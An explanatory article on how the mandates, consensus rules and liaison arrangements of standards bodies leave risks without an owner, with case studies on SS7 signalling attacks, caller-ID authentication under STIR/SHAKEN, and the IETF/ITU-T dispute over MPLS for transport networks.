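# How gaps between standards organizations leave AI risks without an owner

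## How standards organizations divide the work

A technical standard is a published document that sets out how to make, test or describe something, so that products from different makers fit together or reach an agreed level of safety. Standards set the size of A4 paper and the way a browser requests a web page from a server. Most standards are voluntary. Companies follow them because customers and business partners expect it, and sometimes because a law or contract refers to them. Hundreds of separate organizations write standards, rather than a single world authority, and each keeps to its own subject.

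The division of labour works when a problem fits within one organization's subject, but some problems span several. For example, a stranger could start a fire by remotely switching on an empty kettle that its owner controls by phone. This risk partly concerns experts in electrical safety, radio links and computer security, who sit on different committees, often in different organizations. Whether any committee deals with it depends on what each may work on, how much opposition it takes to block its texts, and what one committee can make another do.

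### Mandates

A standards body writes technical standards by an agreed procedure, and its mandate is the subject matter it may work on. The two best-known general bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national institutes, one per country, and their committees draft the standards. Under a 1976 agreement, IEC handles electrical and electronic engineering, ISO handles other fields, and the two settle doubtful cases between themselves.

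The *Directives* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the first single set of procedures for both organizations, also set out who decides a committee's scope. A new technical committee drafts its own title and scope within twelve months of its creation. The draft must win two-thirds of the votes among the committee's P-members, the countries that take an active part, and then be approved by the organization's technical management board. A parent committee sets the scope of its subcommittees, which must stay within its own.

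Computing fell within the scope of both ISO and IEC. In 1987 they merged ISO's technical committee 97 with IEC's technical committee 83 to form their first joint committee, JTC 1. According to the committee's own history, *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee 1 Information Technology*, the aim was to avoid duplicated effort and ensure that the resulting standards worked together. JTC 1 had 24 subcommittees in 2025. The two that matter most for AI are SC 42, which covers artificial intelligence, and SC 27, which covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection.

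SC 42's scope, as ISO publishes it, consists of "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence" and two tasks, which are to be "the focus and proponent" of JTC 1's AI programme and to "Provide guidance to JTC 1, IEC, and ISO committees developing Artificial Intelligence applications". When IEC put the proposal to its own board, it noted that the ISO and IEC boards must both ratify the scope of any new JTC 1 subcommittee (IEC, 2017). ISO's board had comments, and at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, SC 42 answered them in part with a resolution to bring societal concerns into its programme. The boards completed ratification the next month, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

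A committee's scope obliges it to do very little. For committees that deal with products, under a note in the ISO/IEC drafting rules, including a subject in the scope does not mean that anyone needs to write a document on it, only that this committee "and no other" will write one if the need arises. A committee may also list topics that its scope excludes. If another ISO or IEC committee covers an excluded topic, the scope must name that committee; if none does, the scope can list the topic without naming a committee. However, a P-member may appeal against a committee's inaction as well as its actions if the member believes that safety, health or the environment will suffer.

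Other standards bodies define the scope of their work differently. ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, so its full members are governments, though companies can also join. Every four years, an assembly of the members sets up study groups and divides the subjects among them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's protocols, or rules for exchanging messages. It has no members, and anyone can take part by joining a mailing list. A steering group of senior engineers approves the charter that defines each IETF working group's task. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, also uses charters, and its member organizations review each one before the group starts.

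Europe has three officially recognized standards bodies. ETSI covers telecommunications, and its members are mostly companies. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says the committee has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. Much of JTC 21's work is on harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law.

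Industry consortia are groups of companies that write a specification together and choose their own subject. They multiplied in the early 1990s after a change in US antitrust law, and the history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 cites an estimate of about 600 consortia. A company that finds a consortium's scope too narrow can start another.

Within one of these organizations, someone can usually assign a subject to a committee. ISO's management board, for example, can assign responsibility for a topic that interests several committees. In May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) did this on a small scale when it gave resource-efficient software to its sustainability subcommittee, which plans to work with experts from two other subcommittees. No one can assign subjects across ISO, ITU-T, the IETF and the consortia.

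### Consensus

Nearly all these bodies say they decide by consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. Each has its own test for whether it has reached consensus.

At ISO and IEC, a proposed project must win approval before drafting begins. Two-thirds of the P-members that vote must accept it, and at least five of them (four in a committee of 16 or fewer) must also name experts to work on it. SC 42 has 49 P-members, so a subject that 40 countries consider important but only three will provide experts for does not normally become a project. During drafting, the committee's leadership judges whether opposition is serious and sustained. If it is, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but objectors have no veto. All national members then vote on the enquiry draft and, if technical changes follow, on the final draft. To pass either ballot, a draft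 needs at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without a technical comment do not count.

The IETF decides by "rough consensus" instead of voting. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) argues that a working group's chair should look for unanswered objections rather than count heads. Chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a proposal, but only to find out where discussion should start. In one of Resnick's examples, 100 people support a protocol, and five point out that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when that happens. If nobody answers the five, there is no rough consensus.

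A chair may also declare rough consensus for the smaller side. For example, a handful of experts might agree on a design after answering one dissenter's objection, and the dissenter might then recruit 100 colleagues who repeat the objection but can't add a reason. Resnick calls this the hardest case a chair could face. He wrote his document partly because he saw IETF groups sliding into majority voting. The document describes what the IETF community says it believes, which daily practice does not always match.

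ITU-T has two procedures for approving texts. It uses the traditional procedure for texts with policy or regulatory consequences. It first consults all member states, and the study group can then approve the text only if no member state at the meeting opposes it. The alternative procedure is faster and is used for more technical matters. ITU-T opens a four-week "last call" for comments and approves the text if nobody raises a substantive objection. Otherwise, the text goes to a further review or to a study group meeting, which can approve it if no more than one member state objects. The choice of procedure therefore affects how easily member states can block a text, and a revision of the rules by ITU-T (2006) gave them an opportunity to point out that a text might have policy or regulatory implications.

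Suppose 20 countries, all P-members, consider a draft on remote control for kettles. Some object, all for the technical reason that the draft contains no method for checking who sent a command. For the IETF, 20 individual engineers take the place of the countries. The table shows the result under each procedure.

| Procedure | 1 of 20 objects | 4 of 20 object | 6 of 20 object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC final ballot | Passes (5% against) | Passes (20% against) | Fails (30% against) |
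| ITU-T, traditional | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| ITU-T, alternative, at the study group meeting | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| IETF rough consensus | Fails until the group has dealt with the objection | The same | The same |

If four countries object at ISO and IEC, the text still becomes a standard. The committee keeps their comments for the next review, since the rules forbid technical changes to a final draft after approval. At ITU-T, the same four countries can stop the text under either procedure. At the IETF, the outcome depends on whether the group has considered the missing check and given a reason for leaving it out, not on how many object.

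With six objectors among 20 voters, the ISO/IEC draft meets the two-thirds threshold, since 70% are in favour, but fails because more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If two of the six vote against it without a technical comment, their votes don't count, and the draft passes with four of 18 votes, or 22%, against. The two-thirds rule matters when the active members are split over a text but the observer countries, which may also vote, all support it.

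None of the procedures is plainly safer than the others. A weak text passes more easily at ISO and IEC, while at ITU-T a single government can block a good one. W3C falls somewhere between them, because a formal objection there goes to a council for a ruling and doesn't block the text by itself.

### Liaison

Liaison is a formal channel through which one standards body informs or consults another, usually by a liaison statement, which is in effect a letter between committees. In October 2025, ITU-T Study Group 15, which deals with transport networks, sent one to IEEE 802.3, the group that writes the Ethernet standard within the engineers' association IEEE. The form has one line for recipients who should act and another for those who receive the letter for information. ITU-T Study Group 15 (2025) left the first line and the deadline blank. In the letter, the study group thanks IEEE 802.3 for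 an earlier one and reports that it has begun the alternative approval process for a draft. In a companion letter to the parent committee, IEEE 802, it suggests how to communicate about the draft and discusses a joint workshop. Both letters are useful, but neither obliges anyone to act.

Standing liaison goes a little further. Under the *Directives*, a committee must accept a request for liaison from another committee of the same organization. Outside organizations can also apply, but they need approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. Those in the highest class, category A, may attend meetings, send experts to working groups and propose new projects, and the committee must treat their comments as it treats a country's. They cannot vote, though, and the committee need not count a liaison organization's refusal to back a text as sustained opposition.

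SC 42 has more than 85 liaisons. The outside organizations ISO lists for it include ITU, ETSI and IEEE, but not the IETF or W3C, which write many of the rules for how software communicates over the internet and the web. The entry conditions may partly explain the IETF's absence, since category A liaison is open only to membership-based legal entities and the IETF has no members. They would not explain the absence of W3C, which has member organizations.

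The strongest tie short of a merger is the joint working group, in which two committees write one text. Both committees must reach consensus on the final committee draft, and if one belongs to ISO and the other to IEC, both organizations hold a ballot. If the text fails either ballot and the committees cannot agree on a next step, each decides for itself how to proceed. SC 42 now runs more joint working groups than groups of its own, with partners in health informatics, functional safety and financial services, among others. SC 42 and SC 27 both have reason to care about the security of AI, but the 2025 plan by ISO/IEC JTC 1 records a looser tie between them, an "enhanced liaison".

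ITU, ISO and IEC also have arrangements above the committee level for dividing up new subjects. They founded the World Standards Cooperation in 2001 to promote their common system and resolve open questions about technical cooperation. According to ITU's *World Standards Cooperation*, the three aim to avoid duplication and overlap "as much as possible". A coordination group, with five representatives from each organization's management board, looks at individual proposals. Under the terms of reference that IEC, ISO and ITU-T approved, staff alert the group when a new subject might interest more than one organization. The group then has two weeks to recommend a way forward, such as a joint committee, and the three boards decide.

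ITU-T also names a lead study group for each subject that spans several of its groups. The lead group coordinates the others but has no authority outside ITU-T. Pairs of organizations also make their own agreements, as the IETF and ITU-T have done. In April 2026, ETSI and IEC renewed their agreement and agreed to exchange information, be open with each other about the work of their technical bodies, and explore opportunities for coordination (ETSI, 2026).

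Nearly all of these arrangements exist to prevent overlap. ISO and IEC created JTC 1 to end duplication, committee scopes serve in part to keep two work programmes apart, and the coordination group starts work when somebody suggests a subject. Gaps get some attention, but much less. ISO and IEC can set up a temporary evaluation group, normally for 18 to 24 months, whose tasks include a gap analysis, and in mid-2026 JTC 1 surveyed its own groups and national members about future work. However, an evaluation group is not allowed to write a standard. It reports to the management boards, and a standard then requires a committee, a proposal and five countries that can supply experts.

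### When a risk has no owner

A risk is unowned when people have recognized it but no single body meets all three of these conditions. The body must have a remit that covers the risk, an active work item (a project with people and a schedule), and the means to get the result adopted, whether through members who will build it into their products or through customers, contracts or laws that push them to.

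A risk can be left without an owner in five ways, all of which can be illustrated with a kettle. One is a scope exclusion, where the household appliance committee's written scope covers faults but excludes deliberate interference. This is the easiest kind of gap to prove because anyone can look up the scope.

In assumed ownership, each committee believes that others are handling a risk, but no written agreement says so. The appliance committee supposes that the security committee will keep strangers from sending commands, while the security committee supposes that appliance makers will ensure no command can start a fire. The exclusive right without a duty, described above, makes this mistake easy to make. Assumed ownership is also hard to prove, because a committee may have no project for other reasons, such as lack of interest. Good evidence would be minutes or liaison statements in which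 each body refers the problem to the other.

Competing claims arise when two committees start projects and their rules conflict, so manufacturers either pick one or wait. Each committee has the remit and a work item, but neither has a vote in the other. Deadlock can happen within a single committee that has the remit and a draft, when its members cannot reach the agreement that its rules require. As the table showed, the point at which this happens depends heavily on the procedure.

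In an adoption gap, a standard exists but few organizations use it, so the risk has an owner in name only. Formal bodies have faced this problem for decades. In the 1980s, JTC 1 and ITU worked on Open Systems Interconnection, an ambitious family of network standards that governments and manufacturers strongly backed, but the internet made most of it irrelevant. According to the same ITU governance report, adoption of formal AI standards "remains the exception rather than the rule", since companies can choose among unofficial industry frameworks that come out faster. This judgement covers the field as a whole, and individual standards may do better.

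Under this definition, a risk that is being dealt with slowly still has an owner if a committee has the remit, a staffed project and members who want the result. A great deal of harm can happen in the meantime, since ITU gives 18 to 36 months as a common time from proposal to publication. The ISO and IEC secretariats automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with a single extension of up to 12 months allowed. After cancellation there is no staffed project, so the second condition fails. A preliminary work item, which a committee can open to study a subject that is not yet ready, does not meet that condition either, because the committee has not promised to write anything and the item can lapse after 24 months.

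Suppose a government agency has legal authority over household fires, is drafting a rule on remote control, and can take unsafe kettles off the market. The risk then has an owner, even if every standards body ignores it, because any kind of body can meet the three conditions. But the risk has no owner if the agency's rule only requires kettles to be "secure" and leaves the method to a standard that nobody is writing. The agency then has the remit and enforcement power, but the work item it depends on does not exist.

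The last case is a risk that no standard could fix, such as one person throwing boiling water from a kettle at another. Read literally, the definition counts this as an unowned risk, since no standards body has a remit or a project that covers it. That would make the term useless, because standards bodies would be at fault for every kind of human misconduct. The definition should therefore include only risks that a written technical rule, widely followed, would noticeably reduce. This restriction is easy to apply to the boiling water, but harder to apply where engineers do not yet know what the rule should require, as happens with new technology. Those cases need research first, and a committee that declined to write a standard might have been right.

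## Telephone signalling attacks and false caller ID

Telephone engineers have known for more than twenty years that a network should check who sent an instruction it receives from another network, but the rule requiring this is still missing. Two groups of standards deal with this problem. One governs the instructions that phone companies send each other, and the other is supposed to show whether a displayed caller number is genuine.

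### What SS7 does

Telephone networks exchange control messages, known as signalling, to set up and end calls and to find the phone that should ring. Engineers developed Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) for this purpose in the 1970s. Most fixed networks came to use it, as did second- and third-generation (2G and 3G) mobile networks.

When a customer of a British network switches on a phone in Chile, the Chilean network sends the British one an SS7 message requesting the data it needs to check the phone's SIM card, then another reporting the phone's location. The British network stores the location and then sends the customer's calls and texts to Chile. Roaming works only because the British network acts on messages from a company it may know little about.

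Each SS7 message carries the sender's address, called a Global Title, which looks like a phone number, but nothing in the message proves that the sender has a right to use it. According to *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security*, a 2025 decision by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, SS7's designers expected only network operators to use the system and assumed that operators were trustworthy. Someone who obtains a connection can therefore send the same messages as a genuine roaming partner. Attackers have used such messages to locate phones, divert calls and texts, and cut off customers' service.

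### Who wrote which part

Several organizations wrote the rules that mobile operators follow. ITU-T standardized the lower layers of SS7, which route messages between networks. The Mobile Application Part (MAP) sits above them and contains the instructions that only mobile networks need, such as those for reporting a phone's location. ETSI wrote MAP for 2G. Around 2000 the work passed to 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies, including ETSI, that writes mobile network specifications. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, wrote guidance for its members on how to connect to each other.

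There was a reason to leave authentication out of each part. ITU-T's layers delivered messages for many different services, and MAP could be designed on the assumption that anything arriving over those layers came from another phone company. Operators chose whom to connect to, and *Signalling Security in Telecom SS7/Diameter/5G* (2018), a study by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes them as a small, closed group that connected on trust. An impostor would have needed one of them to let him in, so membership in the group served as authentication, though no standards body controlled membership.

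The closest label for this is assumed ownership. The evidence is indirect and consists of the design itself and later accounts of what the designers believed. It is also doubtful whether the risk was unowned in the early years, because few people recognized it then.

Deregulation then opened the group. Existing operators sold access to new operators and to companies that sold mobile service over someone else's masts, sent texts in bulk or offered location services. An operator can sell access by leasing out a Global Title, a type of network address. The lessee's messages then appear to come from the operator that owns the address, which hides their true source from the receiving network. Some lessees lease the address on to others. Sometimes the traffic doesn't pass through the owner's network, so the owner can't monitor it. The operator that earns the fee has little reason to look closely,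 because the customers who suffer are usually another operator's.

### Warnings, thefts and filters

In the early 2000s, before the first well-known public demonstration of the problem, 3GPP specified a solution called MAPsec, which let two networks authenticate and encrypt the MAP messages they exchanged. It later specified a successor, TCAPsec. Operators hardly deployed either. Both networks in a pair had to upgrade and share keys, and a network that rejected unprotected messages would have lost roaming with every partner that had not upgraded. Some operators set up authenticated links with a few partners, but ENISA judged that this could never work for all partners.

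From then on, the problem was adoption. 3GPP was responsible for the standard and had finished writing it, but it couldn't make operators use it.

In December 2008 the German researcher Tobias Engel showed at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, that someone with SS7 access could find a phone's approximate location. In August 2014 the *Washington Post* reported that companies were selling surveillance systems that exploited SS7. That December, Engel and another researcher, Karsten Nohl, presented further attacks at the same conference, including ways to intercept calls and texts. ITU held a workshop on SS7 security in June 2016, more than seven years after Engel's first talk.

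In 2017 the operator O2 in Germany confirmed that criminals had used SS7 to empty some of its customers' bank accounts. The banks sent customers a one-time code by text to approve a transfer, and the thieves redirected the texts to their own phones. The banks had relied on a text reaching only the customer's phone, which SS7 could not guarantee.

With authentication hardly in use, operators turned to filtering. The GSMA's main guideline on the subject, FS.11, sorts SS7 messages into three categories according to who could have a legitimate reason to send them:

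- Category 1 messages should not normally arrive from another network at all, so a firewall can drop them.
- Category 2 messages should come only from the home network of a visiting customer.
- Category 3 messages should come only from the network that a customer is visiting.

Category 3 is the hardest to filter because a false report that a customer has arrived in Chile looks just like a true one. The home network has to judge whether the customer could plausibly be there.

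In ENISA's 2017 survey of 39 European operators, 77% used the GSMA's FS.11 guidelines, but only 28% had installed a signalling firewall. About 76% monitored category 1 messages and 43% the other two categories. Three-quarters gave complexity and cost as obstacles. Most of the operators counted fewer than ten attacks a year, but these counts may miss some, since an operator can't count attacks that use messages it doesn't monitor. Regulators were poorly placed to press operators to do more, because until about the time of the survey the GSMA let only its members read the guidelines.

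European law also had a scope exclusion. Most member states applied the EU's telecoms directive only to service outages. Intercepting a text breaches confidentiality, which came under a separate privacy directive and sometimes a different national authority. As a result, national authorities sent ENISA few reports of signalling incidents, and in some years possibly none. In December 2018, the EU adopted a new telecoms code that extended its definition of network security to confidentiality.

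### The UK's ban on leased addresses

In March 2023 the GSMA published a code of conduct on leasing Global Titles. It strongly recommended that members not lease them. It asked members that still did so to vet their lessees, route the lessees' traffic through their own networks, and allow only the kinds of message that each lessee's declared business required. The code was voluntary, and Ofcom concluded that it had not prevented malicious signalling.

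Much of Ofcom's evidence came from Enea, which sells signalling firewalls and can see the traffic that reaches them. Between January 2020 and February 2024, Enea linked thousands of Global Titles beginning with +44, the UK's country code, to malicious signalling. It ranked +44 sixth in the world by severity of threat, and no other G7 country was in the top ten. +44 came third in a broader count of suspicious messages, which includes some harmless mistakes. Enea has a commercial interest in the threat, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also knew of malicious use. Operators reported 85 leasing arrangements with 75 lessees to Ofcom.

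Ofcom banned the leasing of Global Titles without changing SS7. Operators create these addresses from the mobile numbers Ofcom allocates, so it used its powers over numbering. In April 2025 it banned new leases with immediate effect and gave operators until 22 April 2026 to end existing ones, or until 22 October 2026 for two kinds of service that were difficult to migrate. Ofcom can fine operators that break the rules and take back their numbers, so the risk from leased UK Global Titles now has an owner that can enforce the ban.

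The rule does not cover the +44 numbers used by operators in Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, which each have their own regulator. Jersey's regulator said in 2024 that it was inclined to follow Ofcom, and Guernsey's consulted on a ban in January 2025. Ofcom's *Guidance for number range holders to prevent misuse of Global Titles* also mentions malicious signalling from addresses that nobody had leased, possibly through other services that operators sold to their customers. Attackers can also lease addresses in other countries, so the National Cyber Security Centre urged its international partners to act too, as Professional Security's *Leasing of Global Titles banned* reported.

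The problem will also outlast the UK's 2G and 3G networks. Operators have agreed to switch these off by 2033 at the latest, but they will still need SS7 for customers who roam in countries that keep the older networks. Until the switch-off, customers with 4G and 5G phones are exposed too, because their phones also register on the older networks as a fallback.

In 4G, operators replaced SS7 with a protocol called Diameter but kept the same trust between networks. For 5G, 3GPP specified a security gateway at the edge of each network, so the newest standard covers the risk. The gateway's effect will depend on whether operators use it fully with one another, and MAPsec failed because they did not. BICS, a company that carries traffic between operators, writes that known signalling risks persist because roaming still depends on assumed trust.

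### Signing the caller's number

Caller ID has a similar weakness. The caller's side supplies the number, and for decades nobody along the way checked it. Internet calling made it cheap to insert any number, so a scammer can appear to be calling from the victim's bank. Some substitutions are legitimate, as when a company displays its main number on all outgoing calls. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), estimates that illegal automated calls cost the US economy about $13.5 billion in 2020, including wasted time.

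Standards bodies did develop a check against false caller ID, and the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) describes how they divided the work. An IETF working group called STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) defined how a phone company can sign the caller's number. The IETF's protocols left several ways to do this, so two American industry bodies, ATIS and the SIP Forum, wrote a profile called SHAKEN, which sets out one way for all companies to follow.

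When a customer makes a call, their phone company creates a short signed record containing the calling number and a grade. An A means the company knows who the customer is and that they have the right to use the number, a B means it knows only who the customer is, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The company puts the record in the message that starts an internet call, which uses a format called SIP. The receiving company checks the signature with a public key and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

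A signature shows which company vouched for a call, so someone has to decide which companies may sign. The industry set up a governance authority for this under ATIS in 2018. It sets the conditions for getting or losing a signing certificate, and 11 approved certification authorities issue the certificates, according to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). In 2025 many companies joined the scheme or lost their place in it after FCC orders, according to the governance authority (STI-GA, 2026). No organization ever had that power over who could connect to SS7.

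### Calls that lose their signature

SIP runs only on internet-protocol (IP) networks. Where two phone companies connect over older equipment, which often uses SS7, the message that starts the call has no place for the signed record, so the signature is lost. If a call passes through four companies and the link between the second and third is older, the fourth company receives the call unsigned, even though the first company signed it and the last link uses IP.

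The scope of SHAKEN was limited to SIP calls, and for years no finished standard covered other calls. Congress wrote the same division into law in the TRACED Act of 2019, which required the FCC to mandate STIR/SHAKEN on IP networks by 30 June 2021. On other networks, phone companies had to take "reasonable measures" towards an effective form of authentication. However, the FCC had to grant a delay to companies that relied materially on older networks until a protocol for those networks existed and was reasonably available.

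The FCC's 2020 rules let companies with older networks either upgrade to IP or show that they were taking part in industry efforts to develop a solution. An extension with no end date covered their older equipment in the meantime. The law therefore assigned the remaining part of the problem to every company at once, and a company could meet its duty by joining a working group, even if the group never finished anything.

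ATIS did finish something, and there are now three standards for carrying signatures past older links.

| ATIS method | Published | How the signature travels | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-band | 2022 (second version) | With the call, over the older link | An agreement between the two companies at each older link |
| Out-of-band, several servers | 2021 | Over the internet, through servers that share records | A body to oversee the servers |
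| Out-of-band, agreed server | December 2024 | Over the internet, through a server that neighbouring companies choose together | Every company with an older link on the call's path must use it |

Once these existed, the gap came from companies not adopting them rather than from the scope exclusion, and the industry disagreed about what to do. In comments to the FCC in 2022, credit unions and TransNexus, which sells caller ID software, asked for a mandate. Trade associations for telephone and cable companies objected that a mandate would divert money from the move to IP, which would make the older links unnecessary. The objection was reasonable, since equipment for an older link is worthless once the link is gone. But the extension had no end date, so companies could delay the move indefinitely.

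In April 2025 the FCC proposed to conclude that effective methods were available, end the extension, and require companies to use one or more of them on their older networks by a fixed date. It still considered moving completely to IP the best solution. ATIS says the first two methods work even if other companies on the path use something else, but the third fails if any company with an older link doesn't use it. Calls might therefore still lose their signatures if each company can choose its own method.

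The FCC's May 2026 proposals would mostly tighten the grading and supervision of companies that sign calls, and would also end some other exemptions. A later notice (FCC, 2026) still listed the extension for companies that rely on non-IP equipment, which must run a programme against illegal automated calls in exchange. Under the definition used here, the risk has an owner, because the FCC has had the remit since 2019, has an open proceeding and can enforce a result, though it has not yet set a date.

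The FCC is also trying to remove the older links. In October 2025 it proposed that established local telephone companies no longer have to connect with rivals over these links after 2028 (law firm Cooley, 2025, *FCC Proposal Intended to Speed the Industry Transition to IP Interconnection*). In February 2026 it proposed ending payment rules that may encourage companies to keep older networks.

Rural phone companies want the 2028 date to be a goal rather than a mandate. Their association, NTCA (2026), expects larger companies to shift costs onto smaller ones. Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs* reports that rural carriers were still objecting to their share in October. INCOMPAS (2026), which represents competitors of the established companies, says IP connections are technically mature and blames business interests for keeping older links in use. By these accounts,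 the main obstacle is deciding who pays.

The available figures, which come from companies that sell call-protection services, show little progress. In TransNexus data cited by the FCC, 42.8% of calls arrived signed in the six months to January 2025. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, the shares of calls signed at each grade add up to 41%. Some companies never signed their calls, so not every unsigned call lost its signature on the way. Company size seems to matter a great deal. TNS (2025) found that 84% of calls between the largest US carriers were signed and verified in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% of calls from smaller carriers, many of which still have older equipment.

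TransNexus also suspects that some companies deliberately send calls over older links to remove their own signature, so that nobody can trace the calls back to them. If it is right, a mandate that exempts older links gives dishonest companies a reason to keep them.

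## Two organizations, one protocol: the dispute over MPLS for transport networks

SS7 and caller ID suffered from rules that came late or that few companies used. In the dispute over Multiprotocol Label Switching (MPLS), by contrast, the IETF and ITU-T both wrote rules for the same internet technology from 2006 to 2012, and neither could make the other stop.

### What carriers wanted from MPLS

MPLS is an IETF technology for moving packets across large networks. Normally, each router reads a packet's destination address and works out where to send it next. With MPLS, the first router attaches a short number called a label, and each later router looks up the label, swaps it for another and passes the packet on. The labels define a path, which an operator can steer around congestion or reserve for one customer.

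Telephone carriers also run transport networks, the long-distance connections that carry phone calls, internet traffic and other services. They had built these with SONET in North America and Japan and with SDH elsewhere, two related systems that reserve a fixed share of the line for each connection, even when that connection is idle. Packet networks use a line's capacity more efficiently because one customer's traffic can fill the pauses in another's. The carriers wanted that efficiency but also wanted to keep their familiar way of running networks, including monitoring that quickly reports a broken connection.

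ITU-T's transport networks group, Study Group 15, decided to adapt MPLS. It began work on Transport MPLS (T-MPLS) in 2006, according to Ntoko (2011), who gave ITU's side of the dispute in *Internet interoperability in doubt as ITU & IETF split over MPLS standards*.

### One identifier, two meanings

Every Ethernet frame carries a number, the Ethertype, that tells the receiving device what kind of packet is inside. T-MPLS used the Ethertypes that belonged to MPLS, so a router could not tell the two apart. ITU-T's designers had meanwhile changed, or considered changing, how routers should treat the packets. Bryant and Morrow (2009), in *Uncoordinated Protocol Development Considered Harmful*, list four conflicts:

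- **Labels 16 to 31.** An MPLS router may use any label from 16 upwards for ordinary traffic. An early version of T-MPLS gave 16 to 31 a special meaning, so a T-MPLS device could intercept a customer's packet with label 20 as a maintenance message.
- **Time to live.** Each router lowers a counter in the packet, and a router discards the packet when the counter runs out, which stops packets from circling forever after a fault. At one stage the T-MPLS designers considered letting some devices raise the counter.
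- **The "experimental" bits.** Early MPLS documents reserved three bits for experimental use, though engineers intended them to mark a packet's priority and equipment makers used them that way. The T-MPLS designers did not know this history and used the bits for maintenance levels.
- **Label 14.** The IETF had reserved this label for a 2002 ITU-T monitoring protocol. ITU-T later revised the protocol, but nobody updated the IETF document, and the messages had no version number. T-MPLS also required every router on a path to look for label 14, which would have had major consequences for existing hardware.

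The IETF's MPLS working group wrote to Study Group 15 on 13 September 2006 that reusing the Ethertypes was "architecturally unsound". The study group continued, and about a year later the IETF's leaders, the IAB and IESG, sent a second letter, *T-MPLS use of the MPLS Ethertypes*. They recounted that ITU-T's experts had first presented T-MPLS as a profile of MPLS, meaning a selection from its features, and had then agreed that it was not one. The experts had also promised, they wrote, that carriers would run the two only in separate networks, while presenting material that called for complete interoperability between them.

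The IETF's leaders called the shared Ethertypes a "mutual danger" and proposed two solutions. Under Option 1, ITU-T would bring its requirements to the IETF, which would extend MPLS to meet them. Under Option 2, ITU-T would keep its own technology but give it a new name and separate identifiers throughout.

This letter led the two organizations to meet in Stuttgart in September 2007 and form a Joint Working Team early in 2008. The team's report, *Joint Working Team (JWT) Report on MPLS Architectural Considerations for a Transport Profile* (Bryant and Andersson, 2009), is archived as RFC 5317, one of the IETF's numbered publications. The team unanimously recommended Option 1. It found no technical obstacle to that option and therefore never examined Option 2. Under Option 1, the IETF would define a new MPLS Transport Profile (MPLS-TP). ITU-T would end T-MPLS, refer to the IETF's texts in its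 own, and describe how to fit the technology into transport equipment. Study Group 15 adopted the report in December 2008.

### The argument for one design authority

Bryant and Morrow's document, RFC 5704, is the Internet Architecture Board's general case against what had happened. The board oversees the IETF's architecture, so this is an account by one of the parties. The argument runs as follows:

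1. Two incompatible forms of a protocol in a large network can cause serious outages, and it may be impossible to remove them afterwards.
2. Designers rely on invariants, properties that hold everywhere and for a very long time, such as a time-to-live counter that only falls.
3. A code point, the number that identifies a type of packet, is one of these invariants. Its meaning must never change, and a new meaning needs a new number.
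4. People outside the original design group may not know which properties others depend on. One organization must therefore have the final say over each protocol and its code points.
5. Promising to keep two versions apart does not help, because networks connect to each other by choice, by mistake or during a fault.

The T-MPLS case supports the middle three premises well. For example, the designers misread the experimental bits because they lacked knowledge that the IETF had. The argument also applies to the IETF. In 1994 it published a method for sending internet traffic over SONET and wrongly told implementers they could leave out scrambling, a step that disguises patterns in the data. Networks lost or misread data as a result, and the IETF corrected the method in 1999 with experts from ITU-T and ANSI, the US standards institute.

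However, the premises only show that one organization should control what an identifier means, not that only one should design protocols for a given purpose. Option 2 would have satisfied premises 2 to 4, and the IETF's leaders had offered it themselves. The IETF needed other reasons to argue against a second protocol with its own code point, and the next dispute was about such a protocol.

Bryant and Morrow presented MPLS-TP as the model for cooperation. A reader commenting on their draft predicted in *Call for Comments* (2009) that this conclusion would come to look "rather rose-tinted". Fifteen months after the paper was published, the agreement to cooperate broke down.

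### Two tools for finding faults

Carriers detect faults using a set of functions called operations, administration and maintenance (OAM). The simplest is a continuity check, in which one end of a path sends small test messages at short intervals. If they stop arriving, the other end raises an alarm.

The Joint Working Team had said that a single OAM technology was feasible for MPLS-TP, but had not said which one. Many carriers, including China Mobile and Telecom Italia, favoured reusing Y.1731, ITU-T's monitoring standard for Ethernet. IETF participants from Cisco, Juniper and Ericsson proposed building on the IETF's fault-detection protocol. The IETF working group split about evenly in an email poll, and its chairs then chose the IETF protocol.

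The other side had the majority in Study Group 15. On 25 February 2011, after attempts at compromise had failed, the group voted to give first-stage approval to a Recommendation (ITU-T's term for a standard) based on Y.1731. It was later numbered G.8113.1. Both organizations normally rely on consensus, but each had now settled the question without it.

ITU (2011) blamed the IETF for delay. It said the IETF had promised its technical input by mid-2009 but had not delivered it, and had "unilaterally disbanded" its design team that October. *Ad Hoc group on MPLS-TP*, ITU's page about the joint work, instead states that the team was disbanded because it had fulfilled its purpose and its drafts had moved to the regular working groups. In a statement circulated by Chambers (2011), *Statement relating to today's ITU-T SG15 MPLS development decision*, the IETF and its parent organization, the Internet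 Society, called the vote a serious breach of the 2008 agreement. Both sides appealed to decisions that ITU's member states had made at the same conference in 2010.

The carriers had a reasonable case. ITU counted more than 100,000 MPLS-TP nodes already in transport networks, and they had no standard set of monitoring tools. The Y.1731 tools resembled those staff already used, which would make upgrades easier and cheaper. Some carriers also argued that there were two kinds of network, one descended from the internet and one replacing SONET and SDH, and that each needed its own tools. Ntoko added that G.8113.1 would have its own code point, an important difference from T-MPLS, so routers could tell its messages apart and internet traffic would be unaffected.

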